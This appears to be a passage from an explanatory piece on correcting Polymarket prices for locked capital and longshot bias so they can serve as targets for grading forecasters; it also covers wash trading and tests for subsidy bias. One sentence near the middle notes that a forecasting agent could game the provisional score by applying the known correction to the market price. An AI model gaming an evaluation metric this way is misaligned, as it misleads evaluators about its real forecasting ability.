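Suppose a political contract on Polymarket has a year to run and pays no interest. The best bid is 7 cents, the best ask is 9 and the last trade was a purchase at 9. Traders require a return of 4% a year. A fit to the adjusted prices of resolved political contracts with similar end dates gives an intercept of −0.1 and a slope of 1.1.

The No midpoint is 92 cents. Multiplying it by 1.04 gives 95.68 cents, which leaves 4.32% for Yes. The log-odds of 4.32% are −3.10, and −0.1 + 1.1 × (−3.10) is −3.51, or a probability of 2.9%.

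| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Last trade | 9.0% |
| Midpoint | 8.0% |
| After the adjustment for locked capital | 4.3% |
| After recalibration | 2.9% |

The ranking of forecasters depends on the target. A forecast of 3% is 5 points off the midpoint but almost matches the corrected price. The correction is uncertain, though. If the slope has a standard error of 0.2 and the intercept stays fixed, lowering the slope by one standard error gives a corrected price of 5.3%, and raising it by one gives 1.6%. A grader should rank the forecasters at both ends of this range and treat two forecasters as tied if their order changes. At an adjusted price of 50 cents, uncertainty about the slope doesn't affect the corrected price.

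### When the correction fails

A change in the reward rules can make the correction overshoot. Suppose liquidity rewards had been keeping the price of this kind of contract 2 cents too high, and the exchange then ends them. The midpoint falls from 8 to 6 cents, although the chance of the event is still 2.9%. The old correction turns 6 cents into 1.4%, about half the true chance, because it still removes an error that has disappeared.

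Nobody can check the opening price of a year-long contract until it resolves a year later, so the correction always reflects rules that are at least a year old. Polymarket changed its fees, rebates and sponsorship rules in 2026 alone. Le leaves open whether the measured slopes are stable over time. After a major change, a researcher should start a new sample and either leave long-dated longshots out of the provisional ranking or report them separately until the sample is large enough.

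The correction also fails for individual contracts that differ from their category. If one market in fifty has a large sponsored reward, the fitted line hardly reflects it, and that market's price keeps most of its error. Researchers can use the reward settings to identify and exclude such contracts.

Finally, if developers know the correction formula, an agent can look up the market price, apply the formula and get a perfect provisional score. Only scoring against outcomes can test whether its forecasts add any information to the corrected price.

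### Why trading volume is a weak filter

Researchers often keep only markets with high trading volume because they expect those markets to have accurate prices. Volume limits the price error that a fixed liquidity reward can sustain if the trades are real, but some aren't. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that wash trading made up about 25% of Polymarket's volume.

Other estimates are lower. Dubach finds a share of about 1% in the median market in his sample, with a maximum of 22%. These figures are lower limits because he counts only cases where an account trades with itself or two accounts swap roles in the same market within about four minutes. The estimates can also differ because a few heavily manipulated markets could account for much of an exchange's volume without affecting the median market.

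Faking volume is cheapest for longshots. Under Polymarket's fees before November 20, someone who traded 100,000 shares of a 1-cent political contract with themselves would have paid about $40 in fees and received about $10 back in rebates. The contract would then pass a filter that requires 100,000 shares, at a net cost of about $30. A dollar threshold is harder to reach because the same trade adds only $1,000 in volume. Where an exchange rewards volume, traders may create it just to collect the rewards.

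Genuine volume doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as the earlier results from Intrade and Polymarket showed. In Kalshi's political markets, Le finds a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract, so prices in the large trades were further from the right probabilities. The pattern isn't reliable on Polymarket, but it is still a reason not to weight political prices by volume, because the largest 0.15% of trades on Kalshi make up about 15% of all contracts traded.

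A minimum volume is useful for removing markets that hardly anyone has looked at. Beyond that, the measured calibration of similar contracts is much better evidence of a price's reliability than the amount of trading.

### Two tests for subsidy bias

None of these corrections shows how much of an error comes from subsidies. One test is Dalen's proposed comparison of calibration before and after rewards begin, with similar unrewarded contracts as a control. If rewards make longshots overpriced, the gap between their prices and how often the events happen should grow after rewards begin.

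This test can begin before any of the contracts resolve. If prices are unbiased before and after rewards begin, their average change should be close to zero, because good and bad news balance out over many independent events. A consistent jump when rewards begin would therefore show that the bias had changed. If longshot prices normally move by about 1 cent over the period, around 90 independent contracts would give an 80% chance of detecting an average jump of 0.3 cents. A real study would need more contracts, since longshots mostly drift down a little and occasionally jump a lot. It would also need outcomes to tell whether the prices had become more or less accurate.

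The flaw, as with the Jesus contract, is that sponsors may add rewards just when a question becomes popular, and the same attention can bring in enthusiasts who push up the price. The control group doesn't solve this if the unrewarded contracts didn't get that attention. The test would be much more convincing if an exchange started rewards on a fixed schedule or assigned them at random.

The other test uses the price limits in Polymarket's formula, which requires makers to quote both sides when the price is below 10 cents or above 90. A researcher would compare rewarded contracts priced just below 10 cents with those just above, and check whether the overpricing changes abruptly at the limit. Unrewarded contracts should show no such change. News and popularity are unlikely to differ much between contracts at 9.5 and 10.5 cents, so this comparison avoids the main problem with start dates.

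Its flaw is that the subsidy can move a contract across the limit. If rewards raise a contract from 9 to 10.5 cents, it joins the group that is supposed to show prices without the strict rule. Makers who want to quote only one side also have a reason to push the midpoint above 10 cents. An unusual number of contracts just above the limit would suggest that contracts are being moved across it. The researcher could instead group contracts by their prices before rewards began, but many would then cross the limit and blur the comparison.

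The second test also needs far more data. Detecting a one-point difference in how often 10-cent contracts pay off takes about 14,000 independent contracts on each side. An easier first step is to check whether makers post more bids just below 10 cents than just above, which needs only order book data. If they don't, the two-sided rule probably has little effect on prices near the limit.
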